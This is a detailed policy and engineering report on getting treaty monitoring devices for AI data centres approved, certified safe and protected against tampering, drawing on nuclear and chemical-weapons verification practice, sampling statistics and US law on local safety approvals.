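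Cables add fuel to a room. If the three sensors need 150 m of cable with 0.1 kg of plastic per metre, and the plastic releases 25 megajoules per kilogram, the total is:

150 m × 0.1 kg/m × 25 MJ/kg = 375 MJ

That is about as much heat as 11 litres of petrol. Spread over several rooms, it may not matter, but the fire engineer still has to add each room's share to that room's total. If the tamper-indicating conduit is steel, it also separates the plastic from other fuel. Where the conduit passes through a fire wall, workers have to seal the gap around it and usually the inside too, and the IAEA may want to watch them seal the inside.

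### Containment, the outage and handover

The containment wall is the most difficult part of the cable's route. It must hold back high-pressure radioactive gas during an accident, so operators avoid making a new hole for a monitor's cable. They usually use spare conductors in an existing *electrical penetration*, a sealed assembly that carries cables through the wall. An engineer checks that the monitor's voltage and current suit those conductors and that a short circuit cannot damage the seal. If there are no spare conductors, the IAEA may have to accept a monitor outside the containment.

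Work inside the containment is usually done during a refuelling outage. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure to Support the Introduction of Nuclear Power* (2023), a typical large reactor discharges spent fuel about every 18 months. If a missing drawing prevents installation of the IAEA's monitor during one outage, the delay could be about 18 months. Installing the cameras above the spent fuel pool might not require an outage, since the pool is often in a separate building.

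During the outage, the IAEA typically contracts with whoever is responsible for such work at the plant to lay cables, fit brackets and connect the power. IAEA engineers do all the work inside the agency's own cabinets and sensor housings. Some operators do not let IAEA staff do anything that risks electrocution or affects other plant systems, whatever their training. This division of work resembles the one suggested earlier for sealed devices in data centres.

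Designated operating staff must give permission before affected plant equipment returns to service. The draft safety requirements allow its return only after a documented check that the plant is within its operating limits and, where appropriate, functional tests. The operator also updates its drawings and trains staff as necessary. The IAEA tests its own system and confirms that the data is genuine. At a new plant, it can do this while the operator commissions the rest of the plant.

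Handover also covers later faults. If a remote system stops sending data about its own condition, the IAEA asks the state's safeguards authority for help, and the authority usually contacts the plant. An operator checks the server's screen and indicator light, restarts the server by following a manual, and checks the modem and cables if necessary. These steps solve most problems. At an AI data centre, a rival host could exploit this arrangement by cutting a tap's power and claiming it was a routine restart. The tap should record every restart, and the host should restart it only when the monitoring party asks.

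### The American change test

If the IAEA selects a commercial reactor in the United States, the plant is subject to two provisions in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 75 applies the country's safeguards agreement to companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses, which have to provide design information, keep records, submit reports and admit IAEA inspectors. Section 50.59 governs changes to the plant, whoever asks for them.

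Under section 50.59, the licensee compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. It can go ahead without a licence amendment if the change leaves the plant's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. Four concern more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a safety-equipment malfunction. The others are:

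- a new type of accident
- a malfunction with a different result
- a change that exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release
- a departure from the report's method of evaluation

A camera on a wall beside the fuel pool would probably not need a licence amendment. A monitor that drew power from a safety battery would need closer review, and a new hole in the containment could well require an amendment. A licensee should not treat its duty to cooperate under Part 75 as a waiver of section 50.59, and should confirm the current wording of both rules with the NRC. The IAEA has selected few American facilities for safeguards in recent decades, so licensees have little recent experience of applying both rules together.

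### Sharing equipment with operators and regional inspectorates

The simplest device to approve is one the plant already has. Under *joint use*, the IAEA shares equipment with the operator, the state's safeguards authority, or both. For example, inspectors may borrow the state authority's viewing device for checking spent fuel. INFCIRC/153 encourages joint use indirectly, by requiring the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid duplicating its work. In the European Union, the regional inspectorate Euratom also monitors nuclear material. Its cabinets can look like the IAEA's, so the 2014 guide recommends labelling them.

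Joint use of equipment can reduce costs, the amount of equipment in the plant and the radiation dose to workers. The IAEA accepts it only if the agency can still reach its own conclusions, the data are reliable and authenticated, and authentication costs no more than the sharing saves. The IAEA may seal part of a shared system and check its performance against a known standard. The partners need to agree on these arrangements before they design the system, and to coordinate maintenance schedules and costs.

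In a data centre, the host's own power meters are the best candidates for joint use, and they are the cheapest of the options considered earlier for existing panels. At the site with 400 panels, using them would save electricians from fitting almost all of the 1,200 new sensor rings. But the monitoring party would have more authentication work, and the host would need that party's agreement before replacing a meter or updating its software.

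### Published experience of installations

The 2014 guide reports that hundreds of unattended systems were working reliably in a wide range of conditions. The radiation sensor from one of the first, which dates from the late 1980s, was still in use. The guide also describes problems:

- Water collected in a pipe that guides a sensor can short-circuit the electronics and destroy it. Capping the pipe prevents this.
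- Staff may have to break a seal in an emergency, for example to reach a water leak before it causes electrical damage.
- Plastic sheets around construction work, or lead blankets that protect workers from radiation, can block a camera's view.
- At one large plant, a technical fault, probably a computer virus, wiped out almost two days of measurements. The operator's crane then broke down while staff were repeating them. The teams worked overtime and finished on schedule.

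The guide's examples are anonymous and omit approval times. Its chapter on equipment includes no case of a plant refusing or delaying a device on safety grounds, but this is weak evidence that it never happens, because the IAEA wrote the guide to encourage cooperation. Negotiators should ask the IAEA and several plant operators for dated installation records before setting deadlines for an AI agreement.

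### Reactors and server halls

| | Nuclear power plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Safety authority | A national nuclear regulator takes the lead | Local officials, workplace regulators and insurers, who differ between sites |
| Basis for judging a change | A detailed safety analysis | NFPA 75's risk assessment, if anyone has written one |
| Chance to switch off | Refuelling outage about every 18 months | No fixed shutdown, but often a second power supply |
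| Number of devices | Usually few enough to review one by one | Possibly thousands |
| Life of the equipment | IAEA systems often stay unchanged for over a decade | Servers may change every few years |
| Monitoring party | An international body | Possibly a rival state |

The difference between regulators for nuclear plants and data centres is easy to overstate. The IAEA recommends that a state give all its safeguards duties to one authority, though it acknowledges that some states divide them. That authority is often separate from the people who approve wiring. The nuclear practice worth copying is a national office that passes requests between the monitoring party and the operator, checks that someone has acted on them, and clears equipment through customs. Such an office could not overrule a city's electrical inspector without a change in the law, but it could give inspectors the same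 documents at every site.

The number of seals is a more serious problem. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, an average of about 21 per location. If each of the 6,400 filters at one large data centre had a single seal, that site would need almost a quarter as many checks as the IAEA carried out worldwide that year. At three minutes a seal, one inspector would need 320 hours. The parties would have to check a random sample of the filters or, better, use fewer filters.

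Outages are easier in a data centre because the operator does not have to wait 18 months for one and a mistake cannot release radioactive material. But data centre hardware changes often. If a host replaces its racks after four years, a filter designed for the old racks may become useless, whereas an IAEA camera can keep monitoring the same pool.

Much of the nuclear procedure depends on the safety analysis, because reviewers need something to compare a change with. Many server halls may lack an equivalent, to judge by Lee Kaiser's remark about NFPA 75 risk assessments. The treaty should require one for each hall before the first device arrives. It need not be long, but it should record the circuits, spare capacity, fire zones, detectors, sprinklers and shutdown controls. The operator could then ask four questions about each new type of device or location:

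1. Would it make a fire, an electric shock or a loss of cooling more than slightly more likely?
2. Could its failure stop a detector, a sprinkler or the emergency shutdown from working?
3. Could it fail in a way that the risk assessment does not consider?
4. Would it break a condition of an existing listing or permit?

If every answer is no, the parties could use a standard installation plan that the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) had already accepted, with any permit and inspection that local law requires. Otherwise, the AHJ would review the device individually. A tap with a listed external adapter should normally qualify for the standard plan, but power-line filters and the eight-rack enclosure would not.

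New data centres can avoid some of this work. When a state plans a reactor, the IAEA encourages it to discuss safeguards with the designers early, and the agency ideally wants reliable power and data connections throughout the plant. The builders of a server hall could likewise include spare conduits through fire walls, a labelled breaker for monitoring devices, space in the racks and a metering cabinet outside the main panels. These cost little to add before the walls are closed, and the hall's original permits could cover them.

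## Combining safety testing with protection against tampering

A safety laboratory tests a tap by opening it, heating it and short-circuiting its parts. The monitoring party wants to know that nobody has opened the taps in service, and the host wants to search them for hidden transmitters before they go near its servers. No single unit can undergo all these examinations, so the parties have to agree who examines which units, and when. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) reports that arms-control engineers have worked since the late 1980s on a version of this problem that does not involve a safety laboratory.

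### How one party's examination spoils the other's

According to Brotz, host certification covers both safety and secrecy, while authentication covers whether the data are correct and complete. Brotz makes this distinction in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

Some definitions of certification leave safety out. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes certification only as a check that the equipment reveals no secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also concentrates on secrets. In a data centre, it helps to separate the safety and secrecy parts of host certification. An independent laboratory can do most of the safety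 part, because a shock hazard is the same whoever measures it, but the host will want to do the secrecy part itself.

Brotz sums up both parties' aim as making sure that the device does everything they agreed and nothing else. The host fears a hidden radio, and the monitoring party fears a *hidden switch*, which would let the device behave correctly in tests and give false results in use. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, warn that functional testing cannot reveal a feature that only a particular trigger activates. For example, a tap could wait for a secret 64-bit pattern in the traffic and then hash a prepared file instead of the real data. A trillion random test patterns would have about a one in 18 million chance of including the trigger.

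Each party wants to open the device, and each loses confidence in it if the other has opened it in private. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call certification a prime opportunity for the host to tamper. MacArthur and colleagues observe that both parties usually want to be the last to handle the equipment, but only one can be. Brotz classifies equipment by who last had sole control of it, so a commercial tap that the host bought and stored counts as host-supplied, whatever its brand.

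New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited deployed nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026, resolved the conflict largely in the host's favour. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the monitoring party had to send copies of its equipment 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining the inspectors' equipment and could partly take it apart while they watched. It also stored the equipment between visits. The monitoring party could accept this because the equipment was simple. It consisted of neutron detectors with commercial counters, which the monitoring party tested with a radioactive source. Taps are harder to check than counters, and even eight hours on each of 200 taps would take one team 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

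### Joint design and host-supplied equipment

Traditionally one party designs and builds the equipment, and the other then tries to convince itself that the result is sound. MacArthur and colleagues propose a different order:

1. Both parties design the equipment together and keep identical reference copies.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The monitoring party chooses one copy at random for use and at least one other to take home. Any others become spares under both parties' seals.
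4. The monitoring party examines the copy it took home in any way it likes.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has certified every copy, so the monitoring party's choice of copy cannot harm the host. The monitoring party never opens the copy in use, but it has opened another that the host could not tell apart from it in advance. According to the slides for the same paper, examining one copy is as good as examining the other only if the two remain identical, and MacArthur and colleagues add that "the devil is in the details". Both parties have to keep track of every copy from the moment the host certifies it.

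This was a proposal rather than a working system. An earlier project, AVNG, had only partly demonstrated joint development. MacArthur and colleagues also warned that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical side was poorly understood.

Joint design makes the later examinations easier if the parties agree to keep the device simple. Neither party may add a "black box", a part the other does not understand, and the slides rule out secret keys in the design. Kouzes and Fuller suggest that an older, simpler processor may be better than a fast one full of unused features, because someone has to account for each feature. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further and describes a system with no processor in one part. Its signal board uses ordinary transistors and resistors large enough to inspect individually. The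 paper leaves open how many boards the parties should destroy in testing and how often they should recertify the equipment. It also does not cover the high-voltage supply or the cabling, which would interest a safety laboratory most.

When equipment will have access to secrets, Kouzes and Fuller expect the host to supply it. A host might insist on this in a data centre too, because a tap has access to all its traffic. The monitoring party's main defence is then to choose components at random, using some and examining others privately, which Kouzes and Fuller call perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. They also recommend photographing the circuit boards during inspections and comparing the pictures with a duplicate. Tolk also suggests buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter.

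### What the UK–Norway exercises found

Britain and Norway tried joint design. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes an *information barrier*, a device that measures a warhead's radiation but shows only a green or red light. The two countries agreed on one design and each built a prototype. The device ran on a battery and used commercial parts. The host could swap any module at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors could take the removed one away to check. Even after a measurement, every module except the one that processed the data could be available for checking.

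In June 2009 the partners used both prototypes in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspecting country. The barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it. The host supplied all the equipment inside the secure area so that it would meet health, safety and security rules. The host's staff took the measurements while inspectors watched.

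The exercise is good evidence that rival roles can share a design, but it hardly tested the conflict between host certification and authentication because the partners only simulated both processes. The report concludes that health and safety regulations, as well as secrecy, will determine some of a host's answers to inspectors, so a safety objection does not prove bad faith.

The exercise also exposed practical problems that would affect treaty taps. The inspectors marked each seal with glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern and later compared the pictures. The comparison worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and applying and checking so many took a long time. The host had too few staff, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

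### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty procedure

The clearest legal precedent is the 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited such tests to 150 kilotons. The protocol let each side bring measuring equipment to the other's test site, and it set a procedure for approving that equipment.

First, the host inspected a complete set of each kind of equipment. It received electrical diagrams and specifications at least a week before delivery. It had 45 days from receiving the equipment to state in writing which items it approved and which features it rejected. It could reject a feature that conflicted with its rules on intrusiveness, containment, safety or security. The monitoring party could then modify the equipment and submit it again.

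For each test, the monitoring party could send two identical sets of equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one set for use and added its own seals without opening it. It then took the other set and could examine it alone for up to 30 days. For the sensors and some cables, the parties mixed the items from both sets and divided them at random into two new sets before the host chose. The host could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it examined.

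The party worried about an alteration should make the choice. In the treaty procedure this was the host, because the monitoring party had built both sets. In the Los Alamos proposal it is the monitoring party, because the host has just had the copies to itself.

Because cables leading out of the ground could let radioactive gas escape, the protocol also let the host pressure-test gas-blocking devices and cable segments while the monitoring party watched. If the monitoring party asked after the tests, the host had two days to supply cables that met its own containment rules.

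The monitoring party could save money by sending only one set, but the host would then examine that set alone for up to 30 days before the inspectors used it. Sending two sets gave the inspectors an instrument that the host had never opened. There was little time to try the procedure in practice, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

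### Six conflicts with the safety laboratory

The laboratory has to open a device that the monitoring party has sealed, so that it can attach temperature sensors inside the case and create faults. A broken seal shows that someone opened the case but not what they did next, so the laboratory should work on units that will never go into service. The same problem can arise again years later if the laboratory asks to inspect a tap in a rack. It could look at the outside of that tap and open a spare from the same batch.

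*Design files reveal security features.* The laboratory keeps circuit diagrams and a parts list, which would show where the tamper sensors are. The parties can reduce the damage by making security depend on something random in each unit instead of a secret in the design. The glitter seals worked this way, since knowing the recipe did not help anyone reproduce a particular pattern. A tap could likewise generate its cryptographic key after it is sealed. Knowing the layout would still help an attacker, who, as Cankaya points out, can test attacks secretly on replicas.

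*Factory inspectors may enter a protected workshop.* Listing a product involves unannounced factory inspections, which a commercial factory can accept more easily than a state laboratory. If a commercial factory makes the device, the secret work can be limited to a final step in which the monitoring party adds resin and seals in a separate room. But a tap with resin in it is a different product from the one the inspector saw, so the testing laboratory has to approve the sealing step as well. It will probably treat the sealing room as part of the factory.

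*A laboratory in the host's country could alter a unit.* The laboratory may be independent of manufacturers, as OSHA requires, but still be open to pressure from its own government. No unit that a laboratory has held unsupervised should go into service. A laboratory could also influence the design by rejecting one part until the maker chose another that the host knew how to exploit. The monitoring party should ask which clause of the standard each rejection is based on and choose the replacement itself.

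*Resin and seals change heat and flammability.* Suppose a chip gives off 15 W through a top surface 30 mm square, and 5 mm of ordinary epoxy covers it. Epoxy conducts heat poorly, at about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the temperature difference across it would be:

15 W × 0.005 m ÷ (0.2 × 0.0009 m²) ≈ 417°C

The chip would fail long before that. A filled resin that conducts five times better would reduce the temperature difference to about 83°C, which is still too much in a hot aisle. A 1 mm pad that conducts 3 watts per metre per degree, placed between the chip and a metal lid, would reduce it to about 6°C. The calculation ignores heat that spreads sideways or into the circuit board, but using the pad, with resin only around the chip, is clearly the better design.

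Plastics are normally flame-rated at a stated thickness, so the drawings should specify the resin's grade and minimum thickness. The laboratory cannot short-circuit a transistor buried in resin, so it needs one sample without resin for fault tests and others with resin for temperature tests. Adhesive seals must not cover vents, and the parties should test the seals at the temperature of a warm case.

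*The installed unit may differ from the one tested.* A laboratory's factory inspector checks the parts that matter for shock and fire, not whether a chip has an extra function. Brotz distinguishes two ways of comparing units. In an *exact comparison*, the examining party looks for any difference from a copy it already trusts. In a *functional comparison*, it works out what a design does and checks this against the agreed list of functions. Functional comparison leaves more doubt, and the tools for it often do not yet exist. The parties should therefore do the functional comparison once, on a reference unit, and compare the rest of the batch with that unit exactly. Any firmware change after approval would require a new reference unit.

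### Remedies and their limits

Treaty practice supports two of the remedies, identical sets and witnessed tests. The other two, a laboratory in a third state and a low-voltage supply that isolates the secret part, are engineering inferences, so the parties should try them out before relying on them.

Supplying several identical units solves the first and fourth conflicts because nobody opens the units in service. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the inspectors would supply several copies, the host could take apart all but two, and the parties would use those two interchangeably. The main drawbacks are the need for extra units and the help they give an attacker. A host that keeps a dismantled tap can practise attacks on it, and so can the monitoring party if the host built the tap.

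Witnessed testing works best for short tests on separate parts, as with the gas-blocking devices. Watching a laboratory for several weeks is harder, and a skilled technician can swap a small part in a moment. Witnesses also learn the device's design, though this matters less if the parties designed it jointly. Given the experience in Norway, the parties should agree on the number of witnesses and escorts in advance.

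The third-state NRTL suggested earlier for American approval can also hold the design files. However, either party could put pressure on it, or it could work with its own government's intelligence service. It also cannot complete the host's certification, because its engineers look for shock and fire hazards, not transmitters.

A low-voltage supply reduces how much of the tap the laboratory needs to inspect. The maker can put the tap's cryptographic circuits in a sealed module fed at 12 V through a limiter, a circuit that caps the power. If the module can never receive more than 15 W, even after a fault in the limiter, its supply is class 1 for both shock and fire under IEC 62368-1. The limiter, fan and network parts stay outside the module, where the laboratory can test them. The laboratory would still need to know what the module is made of and whether anything inside it stores energy or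 raises the voltage, such as a battery that preserves the cryptographic key.

This approach has two weaknesses. A module that hashes traffic on a fast link may need more than 15 W, and the laboratory then has to look more closely at the materials inside. The class limits also do not protect against sabotage, since a small soldering iron melts metal with about 15 W. The host can, however, fit a heat-sensitive cut-off to the outside of the module without opening it.

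None of this deals with secrets, but the host can protect them without opening every tap. Tolk recommends testing for radio, sound and high-frequency signals on cables, and the host can run all of these tests on a sealed unit. In Cankaya's design, the host also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can recompute the hashes and notice any extra data.

The monitoring party can also test for tampering without breaking the seals. Vavrek and colleagues fed a radiation detector a random series of settings, recorded its output, and replayed the series later to look for changes. The method detected both of the software attacks they tried. A tap is easier to test in one respect, because the same traffic should always produce exactly the same hashes, whereas radiation counts vary at random. The monitoring party can send the same secret series of packets before and after the host has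 had access to the tap, and compare the hashes. The test covers hardware and software together, but it would probably miss a hidden switch with a rare trigger.

### How many units to examine

If a fraction *p* of a large batch has been altered, the chance that a random sample of *n* units contains at least one altered unit is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 10% of the units altered, each unit examined has a 90% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 22 are clean is 0.9^22, or about 10%. Examining 22 units therefore gives about a 90% chance of finding an alteration. The required sample grows quickly as alterations become rarer:

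| Share of units altered | Units to examine for at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The size of the batch matters little as long as it is much larger than the sample. The parties could test a sample of 22 units from a batch of 200 taps or 6,400 power-line filters. A New START-style examination of eight hours per unit would take 176 hours, a little over four working weeks.

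The formula assumes that an examiner always recognises an altered unit. If examiners recognise only half of them, the chance of success with 22 units falls to about 68%, and restoring it to 90% takes 45 units. An extra antenna or a changed circuit board should be fairly easy to recognise, but an altered chip may be impossible to detect, in which case a larger sample does not help. Cankaya treats any chip that the relying party did not make at home as untrusted even after inspection, which is why each tap contains several devices.

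Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single altered tap. A sample of 22 from a batch of 290 would include that tap only 7.6% of the time. The best protection is to choose at random, after the examination, which tap goes on which link. An attacker who wanted a 50% chance of controlling a particular link would then have to alter half the batch, and a sample of four would have a 94% chance of including an altered tap.

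This protection ends once the taps reach their sites. If the host had private access to them there, each site would become a separate batch. A 90% chance of detecting alterations to 10% of the taps at each site would then require examining up to 22 taps per site, or 110 across all five. Keeping the taps under both parties' seals until electricians install them is cheaper.

### A test sequence for one batch

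The sequence below applies these methods to the earlier example of 200 taps at five American sites. The taps use external adapters, and a commercial factory in a third state builds them to a joint design. Replacing ten expected failures a year for four years requires another 40 taps as spares.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| In service | 200 |
| Spares | 40 |
| Host's private examination | 22 |
| Monitoring party's private examination | 22 |
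| Safety laboratory's check on production | 2 |
| Reference units | 4 |
| Total | 290 |

About one unit in six never goes into service. This figure excludes the four samples for the laboratory's first tests, because the factory makes them before the main batch.

1. *Agree on the design.* The parties sign the drawings, parts list, test software, and specifications for resin and seals. The host has 45 days to object in writing, with reasons, as under the 1990 protocol.
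2. *Test the first samples.* An NRTL in a third state tests the four samples while both parties watch. One has no resin, for the fault tests, and the others are in the same condition as a finished tap. The maker corrects any failure before production starts.
3. *Build the batch.* The factory builds all 290 taps in one run, with chips it has bought anonymously and, where possible, from a single production lot. Both parties photograph each circuit board and weigh each tap. The NRTL's inspector makes the first factory visit.
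4. *Record a baseline.* The monitoring party sends a secret series of packets through every tap and records the hashes, the response times and the power draw.
5. *Seal the taps.* Workers add the resin and close the cases under the procedure that the NRTL has approved. Both parties apply seals and photograph their random patterns.
6. *Check production.* The NRTL picks two finished taps. It opens one to compare it with its file and repeats the temperature test on the other. If both pass, it authorises its mark.
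7. *Ship to a joint store.* The other 288 taps travel in crates with both parties' seals to a store in the host's country. Neither party may enter the store alone.
8. *Draw the samples.* Each party writes down a random number in secret, and then both reveal them. The sum decides the starting point in an agreed list of random serial numbers, so neither side controls the result. The first four taps become reference units, one each for the host, the monitoring party and the NRTL, and one in a third state under both parties' seals in case of a dispute. The next 22 go to the host and the following 22 to the monitoring party.
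9. *Examine the samples.* Each party has 30 days to take its 22 taps apart in private. These taps never return to the store. With 10% of the batch altered, each sample has about a 91% chance of including an altered tap, slightly better than the formula gives because the batch is finite.
10. *Test the rest from outside.* During the same 30 days, the host measures radio, sound and cable emissions from the 240 remaining taps while the monitoring party watches. At 15 minutes each, this takes 60 hours.
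11. *Compare findings.* The parties exchange written results on the same day. If either reports an alteration, all 240 taps stay in the store until the parties have compared the suspect tap with the sealed reference unit and agreed on what happened.
12. *Assign and install.* A second draw decides which tap goes on which link and which become spares. At each site, the parties check the seals against the photographs, and the monitoring party sends the secret packets again and compares the results with the baseline. Electricians then install the taps under the permits that the operator has already obtained.
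13. *Handle removed taps separately.* Once a tap has seen the host's traffic, the host may refuse to let it leave, and Tolk rules out random selection for equipment that has measured a sensitive item. The monitoring party should take any later samples from the spares, which still need replacing from the same production run. The parties can dismantle a removed tap together in the building, and destroy any part that could hold data.

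## Handling refusals, design changes and emergencies

An operator may refuse to switch on a tap that has passed every examination described so far. The operator may say that the case runs hot, which may be true, but a host that wants a few more weeks without monitoring could give the same reason.

### Telling danger from delay

The monitoring party can ask for four things.

| Request | Typical of a safety objection | Typical of a delaying tactic |
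|---|---|---|
| A cited clause | Standard, edition and clause number | General concerns, or a rule that appeared after the parties signed the design |
| A repeatable test | A measurement that both parties can repeat on the same unit and on a reference unit | A private test on a unit that is no longer available |
| Equal treatment | The same limit for the host's own equipment in the same rack | A limit that applies only to the taps |
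| A remedy | A change that would make the device acceptable | No remedy, or a new objection after each correction |

None of these signs is conclusive about whether a safety objection is genuine. An electrician who smells burning is right to disconnect the device without citing a clause. A host with good engineers can find a real clause that almost any installation breaches, and it can keep quiet about a real fault until it needs an excuse. Equal treatment is the hardest sign to fake because inspectors can see the host's own switches, but the host has no equipment comparable to a power-line filter.

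The parties should avoid having to prove the host's motive for refusing a tap. The host gains very little from a false objection if it must keep the link switched off, or accept another form of monitoring, for as long as it refuses the tap.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA over cameras shows how the lack of such a rule can delay monitoring. After an attack in June 2021 damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, Iran removed the agency's cameras and investigated whether the attackers had used them. The agency rejected the suggestion. Iran agreed to new cameras only in December, after the agency offered Iranian officials a sample to examine. The suspicion was not absurd, but an agreed procedure for examining a sample might have cut the six-month gap to a few weeks.

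### Equipment under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into chemical plants, where a spark can cause an explosion. Its equipment rules are in Part II of the Convention's verification annex, which is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The annex is as binding as the main treaty, according to the US government's analysis on the same site.

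Under paragraph 27, the host may not keep out equipment that the OPCW's Technical Secretariat has approved and considers necessary. In return, the Secretariat must take full account of safety at every type of facility where inspectors are likely to use the equipment, and the member states approve the list of approved equipment. Under paragraph 29, the host may examine the equipment on arrival, with inspectors present, and may exclude any item that does not match the approved description or lacks the documents and devices that authenticate it.

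Because danger is not one of those two grounds, safety objections go through paragraph 43, which requires inspectors to observe the site's safety regulations. When member states adopted the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), they agreed that a host may restrict certain equipment for safety reasons. The inspectors and the host should then use another procedure that achieves the same goal. A state may also refuse an item it had no chance to study beforehand.

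The OPCW's *Procedures Concerning the Implementation of Safety Requirements for Activities of Inspectors* (1997) require a host whose safety rules are stricter than the OPCW's to either provide what inspectors need to meet those rules or waive them. An AI treaty could take the same approach to monitoring devices, so that a host demanding a test beyond the agreed standard would have to pay for it or drop the demand.

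If the two sides cannot agree on site, the team leader refers the question to the OPCW's Director-General. The host can block the inspection by withholding consent, but it still has a duty to provide access and can breach the treaty by refusing. The procedure's weakness is that it sets no deadline for the Director-General to answer.

Most OPCW equipment is portable, so the closest parallel to a permanent tap is the monitoring equipment at plants that destroy chemical weapons (Part IV(A) of the annex, full text from the OPCW). The Secretariat sends the host a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction begins. Disputes that consultation does not settle go to the Executive Council and, if necessary, to the conference of all member states. Inspectors get access at least 60 days before destruction begins to supervise the installation of their equipment and test it. Plants that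 were already running had to stop for up to 60 days for installation and testing.

The Convention has a neutral body to approve equipment, but a US–China agreement might not. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 33 arms-control treaties and found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases. They favour a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. Under a bilateral treaty, the third-state laboratories suggested earlier could vouch for equipment, as the Secretariat does under the Convention.

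### What immunity protects

Paragraph 11(d) makes approved equipment that inspectors carry inviolable, subject to the Convention's other provisions, and exempts it from customs duties. Inviolability broadly means that the host's officials may not seize or interfere with the equipment. Paragraph 13 requires inspectors to respect local law, but they keep their immunities. The IAEA's property has similar protection in states that have accepted its agreement on privileges and immunities.

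A tap's immunity does not guarantee it power. The breaker, cable and rack belong to the operator, which has no immunity, so a city inspector can order the operator to shut off the circuit without touching the tap. A tap owned by a rival government rather than an international body may have little protection unless the treaty grants it.

The host's own law can also protect monitoring devices. Section 79 of Australia's chemical weapons statute makes interfering with monitoring equipment a separate offence (Australian Government, 2014 compilation). A similar law for data centres would need a clear exception for emergencies, so that a technician does not hesitate to cut the power to a smoking tap.

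Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot use its domestic law, including local law, to justify breaking a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If a Texas city refused a tap that the federal government had promised to allow, the United States could be in breach even if no federal official had done anything wrong.

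### Whether Washington can overrule a city inspector

The US Constitution places treaties and federal statutes above state and local law, but three Supreme Court decisions limit how far this helps:

- *Medellín v. Texas* (2008): some treaties have no force in domestic law until Congress passes a statute, and the president cannot fill the gap with an order.
- *Bond v. United States* (2014): the Court refused to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's own implementing statute to a woman who had spread chemicals to injure a rival. Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to reach ordinary local crimes.
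- *Printz v. United States* (1997): Congress cannot order local officers to run a federal programme.

Together, these decisions suggest that Congress could use a plainly worded statute to stop a city from forbidding a treaty device, but could not make the city's inspector sign the approval. A federal official would have to approve the device instead.

The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) require certain facilities to admit international inspectors, but a right of access is different from permission to connect equipment to the building's wiring. A statute for AI monitoring should therefore name electrical and fire approval explicitly.

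The Federal Communications Commission's rule on satellite dishes overrides local restrictions that impair their installation. It allows a safety restriction only if the restriction has a clearly defined purpose, treats comparable devices alike and is no more burdensome than necessary. The rule is a useful model, and Congress could apply the same conditions to local objections to a treaty device.

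### Should the local official have a veto?

The argument for giving the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) a veto is that it knows the building and the fire service and has no stake in the treaty. If the national government can approve a device without the AHJ's agreement, the operator's staff may reasonably wonder whether anyone has checked it, and the insurer may raise the premium.

One argument against giving safety officials the final say is that their incentives favour refusal. An official may lose their job for approving a device that later catches fire, but risks almost nothing by refusing a safe one. One cautious official could halt monitoring at a site that matters to both countries, and an operator that dislikes the treaty could encourage the official's doubts.

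A veto for local regulators would also be unequal. An American city can defy Washington, but a Chinese district regulator is part of the same state that signed the treaty. The United States would suspect that Beijing had ordered each Chinese refusal, and China would suspect that Washington could have prevented the American ones.

An official who objects to a hazard in the room should keep the power to stop the particular unit or circuit, because that judgement depends on local conditions and cannot wait. If the official objects to a design that an agreed laboratory has listed, engineers whom both parties accept should settle the dispute by a deadline.

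### Changes after approval

A replacement part can affect the safety certification, the authentication or both.

| Change | Safety evaluation | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| A complete spare from the same production run | None beyond the normal installation checks | Seals and the secret packet test |
| Another listed adapter with the same ratings and limits | None if the tap's instructions allow it | A check for added electronics |
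| An identical fuse or fan inside the case | A basic test after the repair | Opening the case breaks the seal, so a spare tap is simpler |
| A different internal component, resin or battery | Laboratory review, possibly new tests | A new reference unit |
| Firmware that controls the fan, temperature cut-off or battery charging | Laboratory review before release | A new reference unit |
| Firmware that only processes traffic | Confirmation that no safeguard depends on it, and a power measurement | A new reference unit and an examination of the code |

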